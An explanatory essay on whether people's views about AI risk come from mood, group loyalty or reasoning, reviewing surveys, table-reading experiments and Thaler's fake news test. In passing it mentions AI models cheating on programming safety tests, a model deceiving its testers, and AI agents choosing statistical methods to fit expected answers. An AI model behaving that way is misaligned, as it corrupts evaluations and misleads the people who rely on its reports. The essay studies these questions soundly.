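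In a study reported by PsyPost, most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were lonely or neurotic (prone to anxiety and other negative emotions) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were sociable, agreeable, self-confident or comfortable with technology had more favourable views. In *Affective neuroscience theory and attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Montag, Ali and Davis (2024) similarly found that, among 351 participants, those more prone to sadness were also more afraid of AI.

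These are the results that most resemble mood affiliation. Lonely people have no special information about whether AI will take over the world, so it is hard to see how loneliness could justify a higher estimate. But the survey asked people whether they worried, not how likely they thought a takeover was, and neurotic people worry more about almost everything. A neurotic person and a calm person might both give AI takeover a 2 percent chance, and only the neurotic person might agree with the statement.

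Other explanations also need to be ruled out. For instance, a lonely person may be poorer or have a less secure job, and so have good reasons to expect less from AI in her own life.

Montag and other colleagues surveyed 543 people from several countries for *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025). They define "AI pessimism aversion" as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. People's scores on this scale overlapped strongly with their answers to single questions about how positive or negative they were towards AI, which makes it doubtful that the scale measures an error. Judging whether someone is overly optimistic requires knowing how dangerous AI is, and a questionnaire can't establish that. A scale of "AI optimism aversion" would have the same problem, since it would probably pick out people who dislike AI, whether or not they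 are right to.

The same survey found that people who feel in control of their own lives were more positive about AI, and in a statistical model, pessimism aversion accounted for part of this link. This recalls Lerner and Keltner's theory that anger makes people optimistic about risk because it makes events seem controllable. However, the survey measured everything at one time, so liking AI might equally have led people to dismiss its dangers. Montag and colleagues expected people who avoid risks in general to be less prone to pessimism aversion, but the two were nearly unrelated, so a cautious temperament apparently doesn't make people pessimistic about AI.

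A broad opinion about science may matter more than temperament. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses survey answers from many countries and finds that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicts people's evaluation of AI more consistently than anything else. But this belief alone contributes little. Without the question about science, a model that predicts which of two people views AI favourably, when only one does, makes about two more mistakes in every hundred pairs. The link also varies in strength between settings, and in one the estimate is negative, though imprecise.

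Whether this is mood affiliation depends on why people believe in science. Someone may expect AI to be beneficial because vaccines, electricity and computers were. That argument could be weak, since a technology that acts on its own differs from a vaccine in ways that matter for safety. But anyone who accepts it has a reason to be optimistic about both science and AI, so the two opinions should go together.

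### Believing that the world will end

Some people expect a catastrophe whatever they think of AI. For *End of world beliefs are common*, which was out by March 2026, Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 US adults after six pilot studies with another 2,079 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. About a third of the participants believed that the world would end within their lifetime.

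Billet and colleagues measured how soon people expected the world to end, whether they thought humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they felt they had over it, and whether they thought it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about an economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological global risk. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, gives unregulated AI as an example of a technological risk. Since the researchers assigned the five types of risk at random, only about 280 people would have read about a technological one.

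People who expected the world to end soon, and people who expected humans to end it, rated the risk they read about as more severe. Those who expected the end soon were also more willing to support extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem. Billet said in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that this contradicts earlier work suggesting that such people care less about the future. People who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support preventive measures.

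These links persisted when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, so a worried personality doesn't fully explain them. They could partly reflect consistent reasoning, because anyone who thinks humans will destroy the world within her lifetime must already believe some human-made risk is severe. The link looks more like a general mood if she also gives high ratings to risks unrelated to the ending she expects. Someone who expects a nuclear war, for instance, has no obvious reason to be more alarmed than her neighbours about supply chains.

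One result fits neither explanation well. People who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but also supported extreme measures against it more strongly. Petrova reports that the researchers found this puzzling. Some participants may have agreed with the questionnaire's statements regardless of their content.

The survey cannot show that apocalyptic beliefs cause any of these responses. It covered only the United States, and UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* notes that the researchers didn't test the links in Canada, where they had run some of the pilots. A finding about global risks in general may not hold for catastrophic AI risk. The results also don't show whether a person who expects the world to end soon would put the chance of AI ending it at 1 percent or 50 percent.

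### Experiments with headlines and forecasts

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions by AI systems. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits.

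Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Present harms worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

If the headlines had worked by putting people in a generally gloomy mood, they should also have raised concern about present harms, much as the sad stories in Johnson and Tversky's experiment raised estimates of unrelated dangers. Hoes and Gilardi looked for a fall in concern about present harms and found none, but that doesn't show whether concern rose.

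Greater concern about catastrophe also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their estimate of its probability. A woman who thinks there is a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 may not have thought about it for months. A headline about it could make her more concerned without changing her estimate, while her neighbour could read the same headline and move from 3 to 6 percent. If a survey asked only about concern, both could report an increase, and researchers couldn't tell whose estimate had changed.

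People who change their estimate of AI risk after reading a headline may be responding reasonably to evidence. A headline reporting that prominent scientists fear extinction is some evidence that the danger is real, because scientists are more likely to voice such fears if it is. A headline about AI's benefits may also contain good news that justifies slightly more hope. To test the effect of feeling alone, researchers would need to induce a mood unrelated to AI, for example with a sad story about a family illness, and then ask participants for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

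Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecasts of AI progress affected 2,440 US adults' views about job losses from automation, rather than about catastrophe. Participants read about the rapid development of language models, with different timelines for future progress. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. It also says that people predicted automation might come somewhat sooner, but that the experiment did not meaningfully alter their views on when job losses would occur, so any change in their forecasts must have been small. Support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income was essentially unchanged.

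The researchers called these beliefs "stubborn". Someone may keep her belief because she has thought about automation for years and has good reason not to change her mind after reading one short text, or because she rejects any forecast that doesn't suit her outlook.

People can become more worried about AI without changing their views on policy. Support for retraining depends on whether a person thinks it works, who would pay for it and whether she trusts the government to run it, and a shorter timeline changes none of these. The same is true of support for a pause in AI development, so researchers who measured only that support could miss a change in how dangerous people think AI is.

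### Political party

In the United States, concern about AI did not divide the parties in June 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's earlier surveys. If opinions on AI followed party lines, group loyalty might explain a cluster of views better than personal mood.

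The parties did differ in their trust in government to regulate AI. In another Pew survey from 2025, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to do this effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Because the president was a Republican, much of that gap may reflect trust in the administration rather than views about AI.

Neither survey question was about catastrophe, and neither result shows where the parties stand after the events of 2026. Partisan opinion can change quickly once party leaders take opposing positions. If that happened with AI, the timing would help to identify the cause. Suppose Republicans and Democrats gave similar estimates of the danger one month and very different ones the next, after their leaders had quarrelled over regulation but no new evidence about the danger had appeared. Party loyalty would be the most obvious explanation. If both parties'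 estimates rose together after a serious incident, the incident would be a better explanation.

### What a cluster of views can show

Opinions about AI clearly cluster. This would happen if mood affiliation were common, but it would also happen in other circumstances.

The opinions may share a cause other than mood, such as age. Older Germans in Brauner's survey saw both more risk and less benefit in AI. They might be wary of new technology in general, or might reasonably expect to gain less from it in the years they have left. Researchers can partly control for such causes by comparing people of the same age, income and education, but only for the causes they measured.

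Shared knowledge has a similar effect. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public. The experts rated the developments described as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. They may have known more about how AI systems work and which dangers engineers can fix. But people who like a technology are also more likely to make a career of it, and may keep liking it because their career depends on it. Knowledge doesn't always make people more favourable. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. A survey by Severin Field also found two clusters of opinion among AI experts.

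A sound general theory would also produce a cluster of opinions that lean the same way. Suppose a researcher believes that people cannot reliably oversee a system that plans much better than they do. She concludes that catastrophe is fairly likely, that current safety methods will stop working, that companies should not release powerful models freely and that governments should slow development down. All four answers are pessimistic, but three depend heavily on her premise and the fourth follows from it with few further assumptions. A colleague who believes that oversight will improve along with the systems may reach four optimistic answers in the same way. They could settle much of their disagreement by examining the premise, but not by pointing out that the other's opinions all lean one way.

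By Bayes' rule, such a pattern is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose that 90 percent of mood-affiliated people have opinions on AI that all lean the same way, and that 80 percent of people who reason carefully from a general theory do too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. Suppose also that a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a columnist is mood-affiliated and a 70 percent chance that she is a careful theorist. On learning that her opinions on AI all lean one way, the reader should raise the 30 percent to about 33 percent.

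A cluster of opinions is more suspicious when no plausible theory connects them. For example, there is almost no connection between whether AI-generated pictures are ugly, how much water data centres use, and whether an advanced system could escape human control. If, among equally well-informed people, answers to the first two questions still predicted answers to the third, a general feeling about AI would be a good explanation. The same goes for people who find the pictures beautiful, think the water use trivial and dismiss the danger. A link between a trait such as loneliness and judgments of risk would be suspicious for a similar reason, provided that researchers ask for a probability and not just whether people worry.

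Even a strong pattern across a population is a poor guide to any one person's views. In Brauner's German survey, the correlation between a person's ratings of AI's risk and benefit was −0.64, which is strong for opinion research. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about one in five people whose risk ratings are one standard deviation above average also see more benefit in AI than average.

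## Testing whether people misread evidence about AI

A person who likes AI and sees little risk in it may be right, so a survey of attitudes can't show that she is mistaken. Researchers instead need to ask a question with a known answer and check whether people get it wrong more often when the right answer is unwelcome. Several teams have done this with political topics, and at least one with AI in public services. In the AI research, people's attitudes to AI had a large effect on how they read simple tables. It is harder to prove that hopes or fears were responsible, because honest expectations could have had the same effect.

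### Parking permits, cars and parole

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments with adults in Germany. In one experiment, 1,692 people judged how well AI processed applications for residents' parking permits. In the other, 2,464 people judged the safety of self-driving cars and the accuracy of AI forecasts about which prisoners would commit another severe crime after early release.

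Before seeing any evidence, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI, such as whether it impressed them or seemed sinister. They also said whether the government should regulate it more strictly. They then read a table of results from a supposed evaluation and chose which of two statements about the results was correct. One version of the parking table compared clerks with AI. Participants did not see the last column.

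| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

The clerks satisfied 348 of 446 applicants, or 78 percent, and the AI satisfied 202 of 243, or 83 percent. The AI therefore did better, but anyone who compares only 348 with 202 will wrongly conclude that the clerks did.

Other participants saw the same numbers with the rows swapped, so that the clerks did better. The rest saw one of these two tables with the labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B" instead of clerks and AI. In every version, the row with fewer people had the better record. The car table followed the same pattern. One row had 223 test drives without a dangerous fault and 75 with one (75 percent without), and the other had 107 and 21 (84 percent without). The parole table reused the parking numbers.

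The neutral labels are used to test how well people with different attitudes to AI read such tables when AI isn't involved. If enthusiasts did better than sceptics on a table that favoured AI, they might just be better with numbers, but then they should also do better when the labels are "municipality A" and "municipality B". In the parking experiment, attitudes to AI made no difference to accuracy under the neutral labels.

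Participants who saw labels that mentioned AI were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer than those who saw neutral labels when it strongly agreed with their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly conflicted. The results for self-driving cars were similar. In the parole experiment, accuracy fell when the correct answer conflicted with participants' attitudes but did not noticeably rise when it agreed with them.

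If half of the people with neutral labels answered the parking question correctly, close to the 52 percent average in that experiment, about 70 percent of people with a very welcome answer would get it right, compared with fewer than 30 percent of people with a very unwelcome one. Guessing would give 50 percent, so carelessness alone can't explain the lower figure. Some participants may have stopped too early, as in Ditto and Lopez's experiment with the saliva test. At a glance, the row with the larger numbers seems to have won. Someone who likes that answer can accept it, while someone who dislikes it has a reason to work out the percentages. Other participants may have ignored the table and stated what they already believed.

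These estimates describe people at the two ends of the attitude scale, so the gap between more typical participants was smaller. They also combine results from enthusiasts who saw AI lose and sceptics who saw it win, so they can't show which group misread the evidence more.

The parking participants may also have paid less attention than the others. Only 52 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 61 percent for parole, which used the same numbers, and 66 percent for cars. When Hemesath and Tepe compared fast and slow respondents, the parking results varied more than those of the other experiment, though the general trend was the same.

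Views on regulation had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the parking experiment, they made no significant difference compared with the neutral labels. For cars, they had a mild effect in the expected direction, but they were also slightly related to accuracy under the neutral labels, so Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about this result. For parole, an answer that conflicted with a participant's view on regulation lowered accuracy by up to 15 points, while an answer that agreed with it made no significant difference.

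The contrast may come partly from how the researchers measured these views. They had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers barely correlated, so they used only one. A single question usually measures an opinion less precisely than a long scale, which weakens any correlation with other answers. When they repeated the analysis with a different question, about whether individuals should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were much stronger.

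The experiments concerned particular uses of AI, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe. They show that people can misread a table of four numbers in a way that fits their attitude to AI. A report on whether a model deceived its testers is much harder to read and leaves more room for interpretation, so attitudes might matter at least as much there. But a safety researcher who spends a day on the report may catch the kind of error that a survey participant makes in a minute.

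### The gun-control experiment and its replications

Hemesath and Tepe adapted a design from research on political disputes. The best-known study to use it is Kahan, Peters and colleagues' *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). In 2013, they gave 1,111 American adults a table about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The skin-cream table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse, with and without the cream. The gun table showed how many cities had crime rise or fall, with and without a ban. They used the same four numbers for both topics and swapped the column headings to change which conclusion was correct.

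*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people notice that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control and 84 percent of those without it, so these figures favour gun control. Hemesath and Tepe later used the same numbers in a version about cars.

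Fifty-nine percent of Kahan's participants got the problem wrong. Those with high numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully, did better on the skin cream version. On the gun control version, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Participants were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it conflicted with them, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

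Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, to protect their standing in a political group. They think this is understandable, because an ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she could lose friends or work by holding an opinion her group rejects. Their theory is about group loyalty, which is not quite the same as mood affiliation. It also suggests that in disputes about AI, the technically skilled people on each side could be the most biased.

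The evidence for that implication was not very precise. The extra 20 points of bias among numerate participants had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been very small. Later experiments mostly failed to find it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reviewed the independent replication attempts and counted one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results.

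Kahan and a co-author had argued that some failed replications came from small, unrepresentative samples of Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the US population, and confirmed with one of the original authors that it was suitable. They tested gun control and four other divisive topics. More numerate participants were more accurate whether or not the correct answer suited their politics, and numeracy did not change the size of the political gap. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

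*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that numerate people were less biased overall, and that numeracy did not change the link between people's attitudes and the direction of their bias. Kahan's experiment is therefore not proof that experts on AI are especially good at fooling themselves.

The simpler finding, that people read welcome evidence more accurately, has held up better. Across Stagnaro's five topics, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. So researchers can't assume that people will misread evidence about a subject just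 because they argue about it.

### When distrust of a table is reasonable

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the standard designs often can't show that political motives caused the answers, because a person's politics usually go together with her prior beliefs. A table that offends a Republican also tends to surprise him, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of surprising evidence.

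The car experiment can illustrate this. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that self-driving cars are more reliable than ordinary ones. She also thinks a published test of this kind points to the better vehicle 80 percent of the time. She reads a table in which self-driving cars win and does the arithmetic correctly. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so by Bayes' rule her odds become

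$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9},$$

which is a probability of about 31 percent. She should still say that ordinary cars are probably more reliable. An enthusiast who starts at 90 percent and trusts the test equally should move to about 97 percent. Like the two doctors who read the same test strip, they still disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

The neutral labels rule out a difference in arithmetic skill, but they can't show whether participants misread the evidence because of their hopes and fears or because of their expectations. Nobody has a prior opinion about Municipality A, so the neutral labels remove both. The attitude questions don't separate the two either. Hemesath and Tepe's scale covered excitement and discomfort, but also whether AI improves performance and whether it makes errors. A person who says that AI makes many errors is partly reporting what she expects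 the table to show.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what participants were asked. If they were asked what the table shows, their prior beliefs are irrelevant, since someone can distrust a study and still report its result. Hemesath and Tepe's questions all began with "Based on this information", which suggests a question about the table, but then asked what participants thought. A participant could take this to mean "which system did better here?" or "having seen this, which system do you believe is better?"

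The wording of the answer options affects how we should interpret a wrong answer. In the parking experiment, participants chose between statements that one way of processing applications "is rated better" than the other. These statements were about the ratings in the table, so a sceptic who understood the table had little reason to deny that the AI was rated better. In the car experiment, participants chose between the general claims that self-driving cars are more reliable than conventional ones, or the reverse. A sceptic who understood the data could still reject the first claim because of everything else she knew.

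Attitudes had about as strong an effect for parking as for cars. If people had only been stating reasonable beliefs, the effect should have been weaker for parking. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it isn't decisive, because the experiments had different participants, and some may not have noticed the wording.

Stagnaro and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by measuring participants' prior beliefs about each topic as well as asking them what the study's results indicated. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the political gap only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. People were also 6 points more likely to be correct when the answer matched their prior beliefs. So expectations mattered, and something connected with politics apparently did too. The remaining 8.1 points may include some effect of expectations, because survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly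 and controlling for the answers may not remove the beliefs' full effect.

Expectations could also influence people who are trying to report only what the table shows. An accountant rechecks a total that surprises her and accepts one that looks right. This is a sensible way to save time, but she catches more of the errors that produce surprising totals than of those that produce plausible ones. Similarly, someone who expects clerks to outperform AI has less reason to check her first impression that they did. Her attitude toward AI may therefore lead her to misread the table even if she doesn't want the clerks to win.

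The political scientist Andrew Little has analysed how motivated reasoning can resemble Bayesian updating. Hemesath and Tepe discuss a model of his in which people sometimes completely reject evidence that would lead to less pleasant beliefs, but otherwise update as usual. Hemesath and Tepe suggest attributing the table to different sources, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. If participants reject unwelcome tables because they doubt the source, a source they trust should reduce the gap. If they are making mistakes with the percentages, the source should matter much less.

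Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, cites Little for the point that when a conclusion fits someone's prior beliefs, you often can't tell from the conclusion whether their reasoning was Bayesian or motivated. Yang therefore examines how the reasoner reached it. He studied AI agents, language models that can write and run their own code, because they leave a record of each step. In one experiment, he gave four agents identical medical data and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. He described the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X". The agents found it harmful more often when the label was alcohol, which they had earlier rated as the most likely cause.

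That result alone is compatible with good Bayesian reasoning. But the label also changed how some agents worked, including how many analyses they ran and which statistical methods they chose. A reasoner who wants only the truth should not choose a method because it gives the expected answer. Yang treats these changes as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, clearest in the medical task and weaker in the tasks about elections and war. Researchers could test people in the same way by recording which parts of an AI safety report they open, how long they spend on its methods, and whether they check a reassuring result as carefully as an alarming one.

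### A message that should not change anyone's trust

Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) removes the effect of prior beliefs instead of estimating it afterwards. It gives people a message that contains no information about whether its source is honest. If their trust in the source depends on the message's content, ordinary Bayesian reasoning can't explain why.

In Thaler's experiment, a participant first answers a factual question with her median guess, a number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. The participant then receives a message saying that the answer is greater or less than her guess. The message comes from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong, and she doesn't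 know which. Finally, she states the chance that it came from True News. She earns points for accuracy, and more points give her a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose she guesses 50 per million and thinks that either source is equally likely. From her point of view, there are four equally probable cases:

| Source | Answer is above 50 | Answer is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| True News | says "greater" (25%) | says "less" (25%) |
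| Fake News | says "less" (25%) | says "greater" (25%) |

If the message is "greater", she must be in one of two cases. Either the answer is above 50 and True News sent the message, or the answer is below 50 and Fake News sent it. The probability that it came from True News is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.25} = 0.5,$$

exactly what it was before. The same calculation for "less" also gives 0.5.

The result holds even if she doesn't start with equal trust. If she thinks there is a 70 percent chance of getting True News, "greater" comes from True News in 35 percent of all cases and from Fake News in 15 percent. After seeing "greater", her trust should be 0.35 divided by 0.50, which is still 70 percent.

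It matters that the guess is her median. If she had guessed 50 while thinking there was an 80 percent chance that the answer was higher, a "greater" message would match her expectations. If she initially thought the source was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, she should then raise her estimate that it was honest to 80 percent. This reasonable reaction complicates the table experiments. Thaler avoids it by fitting each message to the person's own beliefs, so that both messages are equally surprising to her. Someone who clings to her prior beliefs, or who underreacts to all evidence, should also trust the two messages equally.

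Thaler recruited about 1,000 Americans online in June 2018 and tested nine political topics, including crime, climate change, immigration and gun laws. He expected Republicans to prefer to believe that the murder rate was high under Obama, a Democrat, and Democrats to prefer to believe it was low. On average, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The difference was clear in eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. Participants also put more trust in messages saying they had done better on the quiz than they had guessed.

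For comparison, Thaler included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted messages that suited their party about 4 points more than messages about neutral questions, and trusted messages that went against it about 5 points less, which suggests that they trusted welcome news too much as well as unwelcome news too little.

On the political topics, participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. This can happen because people's guesses tend to err in the direction they prefer. If a Republican's guess for the murder rate is too high, a True News message tells him that the rate is lower than he guessed, and a Fake News message tells him that it is higher. He is more inclined to believe the Fake News message. Half of the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message, and they were more likely to follow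 messages that suited their party. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

Thaler considered several other explanations. Participants who merely wanted to express support for their party could have done so in their first guess, and would have had no reason to move further in the same direction afterwards. Misunderstanding the word "median" should have mattered most for people with lopsided beliefs, but the result was similar among people whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess. It is harder to rule out that some people's first guesses were hasty, and that a second look at the question reminded them of reasons favouring their party.

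### A similar test for AI

To run this test on AI, researchers would need numerical questions with established answers that participants are unlikely to know. For instance, they could ask how many times a model cheated in a published safety test that gave it 400 opportunities to cheat on programming tasks. Each participant would give a guess they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, receive a message that the true number is higher or lower, and say how likely the message is to be true.

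Suppose a worried participant guesses 120 and a hopeful one guesses 30. Neither guess is evidence of bias, because the two may have read different things about such models. But if both have stated their medians honestly, each should trust "higher" and "lower" equally. If worried participants on average gave "higher" 58 percent and "lower" 49 percent, they would be trusting alarming news more than they should. Hopeful participants who did the reverse would be giving too much trust to reassuring news. Researchers could measure each group's gap separately, which Hemesath and Tepe's combined analysis does not do.

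A high answer should not be alarming in every question, because some participants may just find "higher" messages more believable. Researchers could add a question to which a high answer is reassuring, such as how many of 400 reported security faults a company repaired within a month. They should also avoid questions that many people would answer with zero, because a count cannot be negative, so nobody can think it equally likely to be above or below zero. Ideally, they would measure participants' outlook before mentioning AI, using questions about technology or the future in general.

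Such an experiment need not be very large. Thaler's estimate of the 9-point gap had a standard error of 0.6 points, based on 7,902 ratings by about 900 people. If 900 people each answered only one AI question, there would be about a ninth as much data, so the standard error would roughly triple to 1.8 points. A 9-point gap would still be easy to detect. Asking several questions would be better, though, because the result from a single question might depend on something peculiar to it.

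A gap would not show why someone leaned one way. Thaler explains his results by assuming that people trust messages that support beliefs they find attractive. This explanation fits someone who hopes AI is safe better than someone who is frightened of it, who may believe alarming messages without wanting them to be true. The test would detect the frightened person's error just as well, but "motivated reasoning" might be the wrong name for it.

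Thaler's topics did not include AI, and nobody can run his test on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The researchers must know whether the correct answer is above or below a participant's guess. If a participant puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 percent, no researcher knows whether the correct figure is higher or lower. Even the outcome would not show who was right, because humanity could survive whether the risk was 5 percent or 50 percent.

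The nearest checkable question might be about other people's estimates. Researchers could ask participants for the median probability of extinction by 2100 that AI experts gave in a particular survey, then send them messages saying the number is "higher" or "lower". A participant who trusted "higher" more than "lower" would be misjudging evidence about expert opinion. This alone wouldn't show that she makes the same mistake in her own estimate of the danger, because she might think the experts are wrong and give their opinion no weight.

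## Judging an accusation of mood affiliation

Nobody can run Thaler's test on a person's P(doom), so people who suspect that an opponent's estimate comes from a mood usually cite his friends, income or tone as evidence. Both sides of the AI debate make such accusations, and some are probably true. If a mood did produce someone's estimate, the fact that he holds it is little evidence about AI, but the estimate could still be right.

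### Accusations against worried people

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He called the public discussion of AI a moral panic, compared the people most worried about extinction to earlier apocalyptic cults, and described safety researchers as "paid to be doomers". A writer for the Social Science Research Council is gentler, but also sees the warnings as expressing "repressed ancient anxieties".

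An accusation of mood affiliation is most plausible when it explains how the mood could have come before the belief. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a historical parallel. Right after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. The war had killed about as large a share of people as some earlier wars between great powers, but many had believed that humanity was leaving such wars behind, and they lost their faith in progress. If worry about AI began in the same way, the people who worry about it should have lost that faith before they read anything about AI, and they would have worried about some other apocalypse if AI research had stalled. The parallel is awkward for the accuser, though, because weapons did become more powerful, and within thirty years a single bomb could destroy a city.

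A simpler accusation is that some people are gloomy about everything. If someone has expected disaster from government debt, overpopulation and several viruses, his listeners have little reason to raise their own estimates of AI risk when he expects disaster from AI too.

Group loyalty is harder to see from outside. A safety researcher may get her salary from a foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, and her housemates and closest friends may work on the same problem. If she concluded that the risk was 0.1 percent, she might have to change jobs and explain herself to the people she lives with. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes organised, well-funded groups that lobby for regulation and have members in key government posts, so many people may be in her position.

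### Accusations against dismissive people

It is comforting to believe that AI poses no danger. A father who reads that his children have a one in five chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would want to find a flaw in the argument, and once he finds one, he may not check whether anyone has answered it. Commercial interest can have the same effect. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and strict regulation of AI could cost it a lot of money.

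Attachment to progress can bias people who have nothing to gain financially. Someone who has spent twenty years defending vaccines and nuclear power against false alarms will recognise the tone of a new warning, and may assume that its content is familiar too.

Commercial interest is an especially unreliable explanation for claims that AI is safe, because people also use it to explain alarm. When the leaders of AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Predictions of apocalypse can make a company's product seem powerful. Critics can therefore accuse an executive of protecting profits if he calls AI safe and of advertising if he calls it deadly. Because commercial interest would explain either statement, we can't use it to determine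 which one is true.

Critics of present-day AI are accused of defending their livelihoods. An illustrator who has lost half her commissions to image generators has reason to hope that the pictures are bad, that the companies broke copyright law and that the whole industry will go bankrupt. If she believes all three, and also that data centres are ruining the climate, her anger may explain why she holds all four beliefs. But she also knows what clients used to pay, what they pay now and how often they ask her to repair a generated picture, so she is a better witness on those questions than someone with nothing at stake. She has no special knowledge of whether future systems will escape human control, and it is hard to say which way her anger would push her. She might dismiss the danger because it makes the technology sound impressive, or accept it because it makes the companies look bad.

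### The Dial of Progress

In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried in unusual detail to explain his opponents' behaviour. He respected both Cowen and Andreessen but thought their recent writing on AI risk contained bizarrely poor arguments. He suggested that they weren't trying to describe the risk accurately. In his theory, they believe that public debate can't handle detail and can only turn a single dial, which sets how freely society permits new activity of every kind, from housing to energy to AI. They also believe that civilisation will prosper if people turn the dial up and perish if they turn it down.

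Ideally, society would encourage progress in every field, with a narrow exception for AI systems that might kill everyone. But if the public can't understand that exception, any talk of extinction reduces support for progress in general. Someone who believes the public can't understand it will promote progress and judge each argument by its effect on that support rather than its accuracy.

Mowshowitz quoted a public exchange from March 2020 in support. Robin Hanson had proposed allowing small groups to deliberately infect themselves with Covid and then isolate. Cowen objected that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". So Cowen did believe in something like a dial, at least in an emergency, but it doesn't follow that he would misstate his own beliefs to turn it.

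One of Mowshowitz's readers thought instead that Cowen, and especially Andreessen, were "doing normal motivated reasoning" and had reached their conclusion long before they considered the arguments in detail. The difference matters in practice because an advocate who knows what he is leaving out can make a deal, while a motivated reasoner thinks he is right and has no reason to accept one. Mowshowitz proposed several such deals. In one, people worried about AI would campaign harder for housing and energy, and the advocates of progress would turn their attention to those subjects and away from AI.

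The explanations also make different predictions:

| | Deliberate advocacy | Ordinary motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimate of the risk | Higher than the public one | Same as the public one |
| Estimate when money depends on accuracy | Moves to the private figure | Changes little |
| If regulation were impossible | Admits the danger more freely | Changes little |
| Reading safety papers alone | Checks all of them equally | Checks alarming ones harder |
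| After a strong counterargument | Changes his mind but not his articles | Changes neither much |

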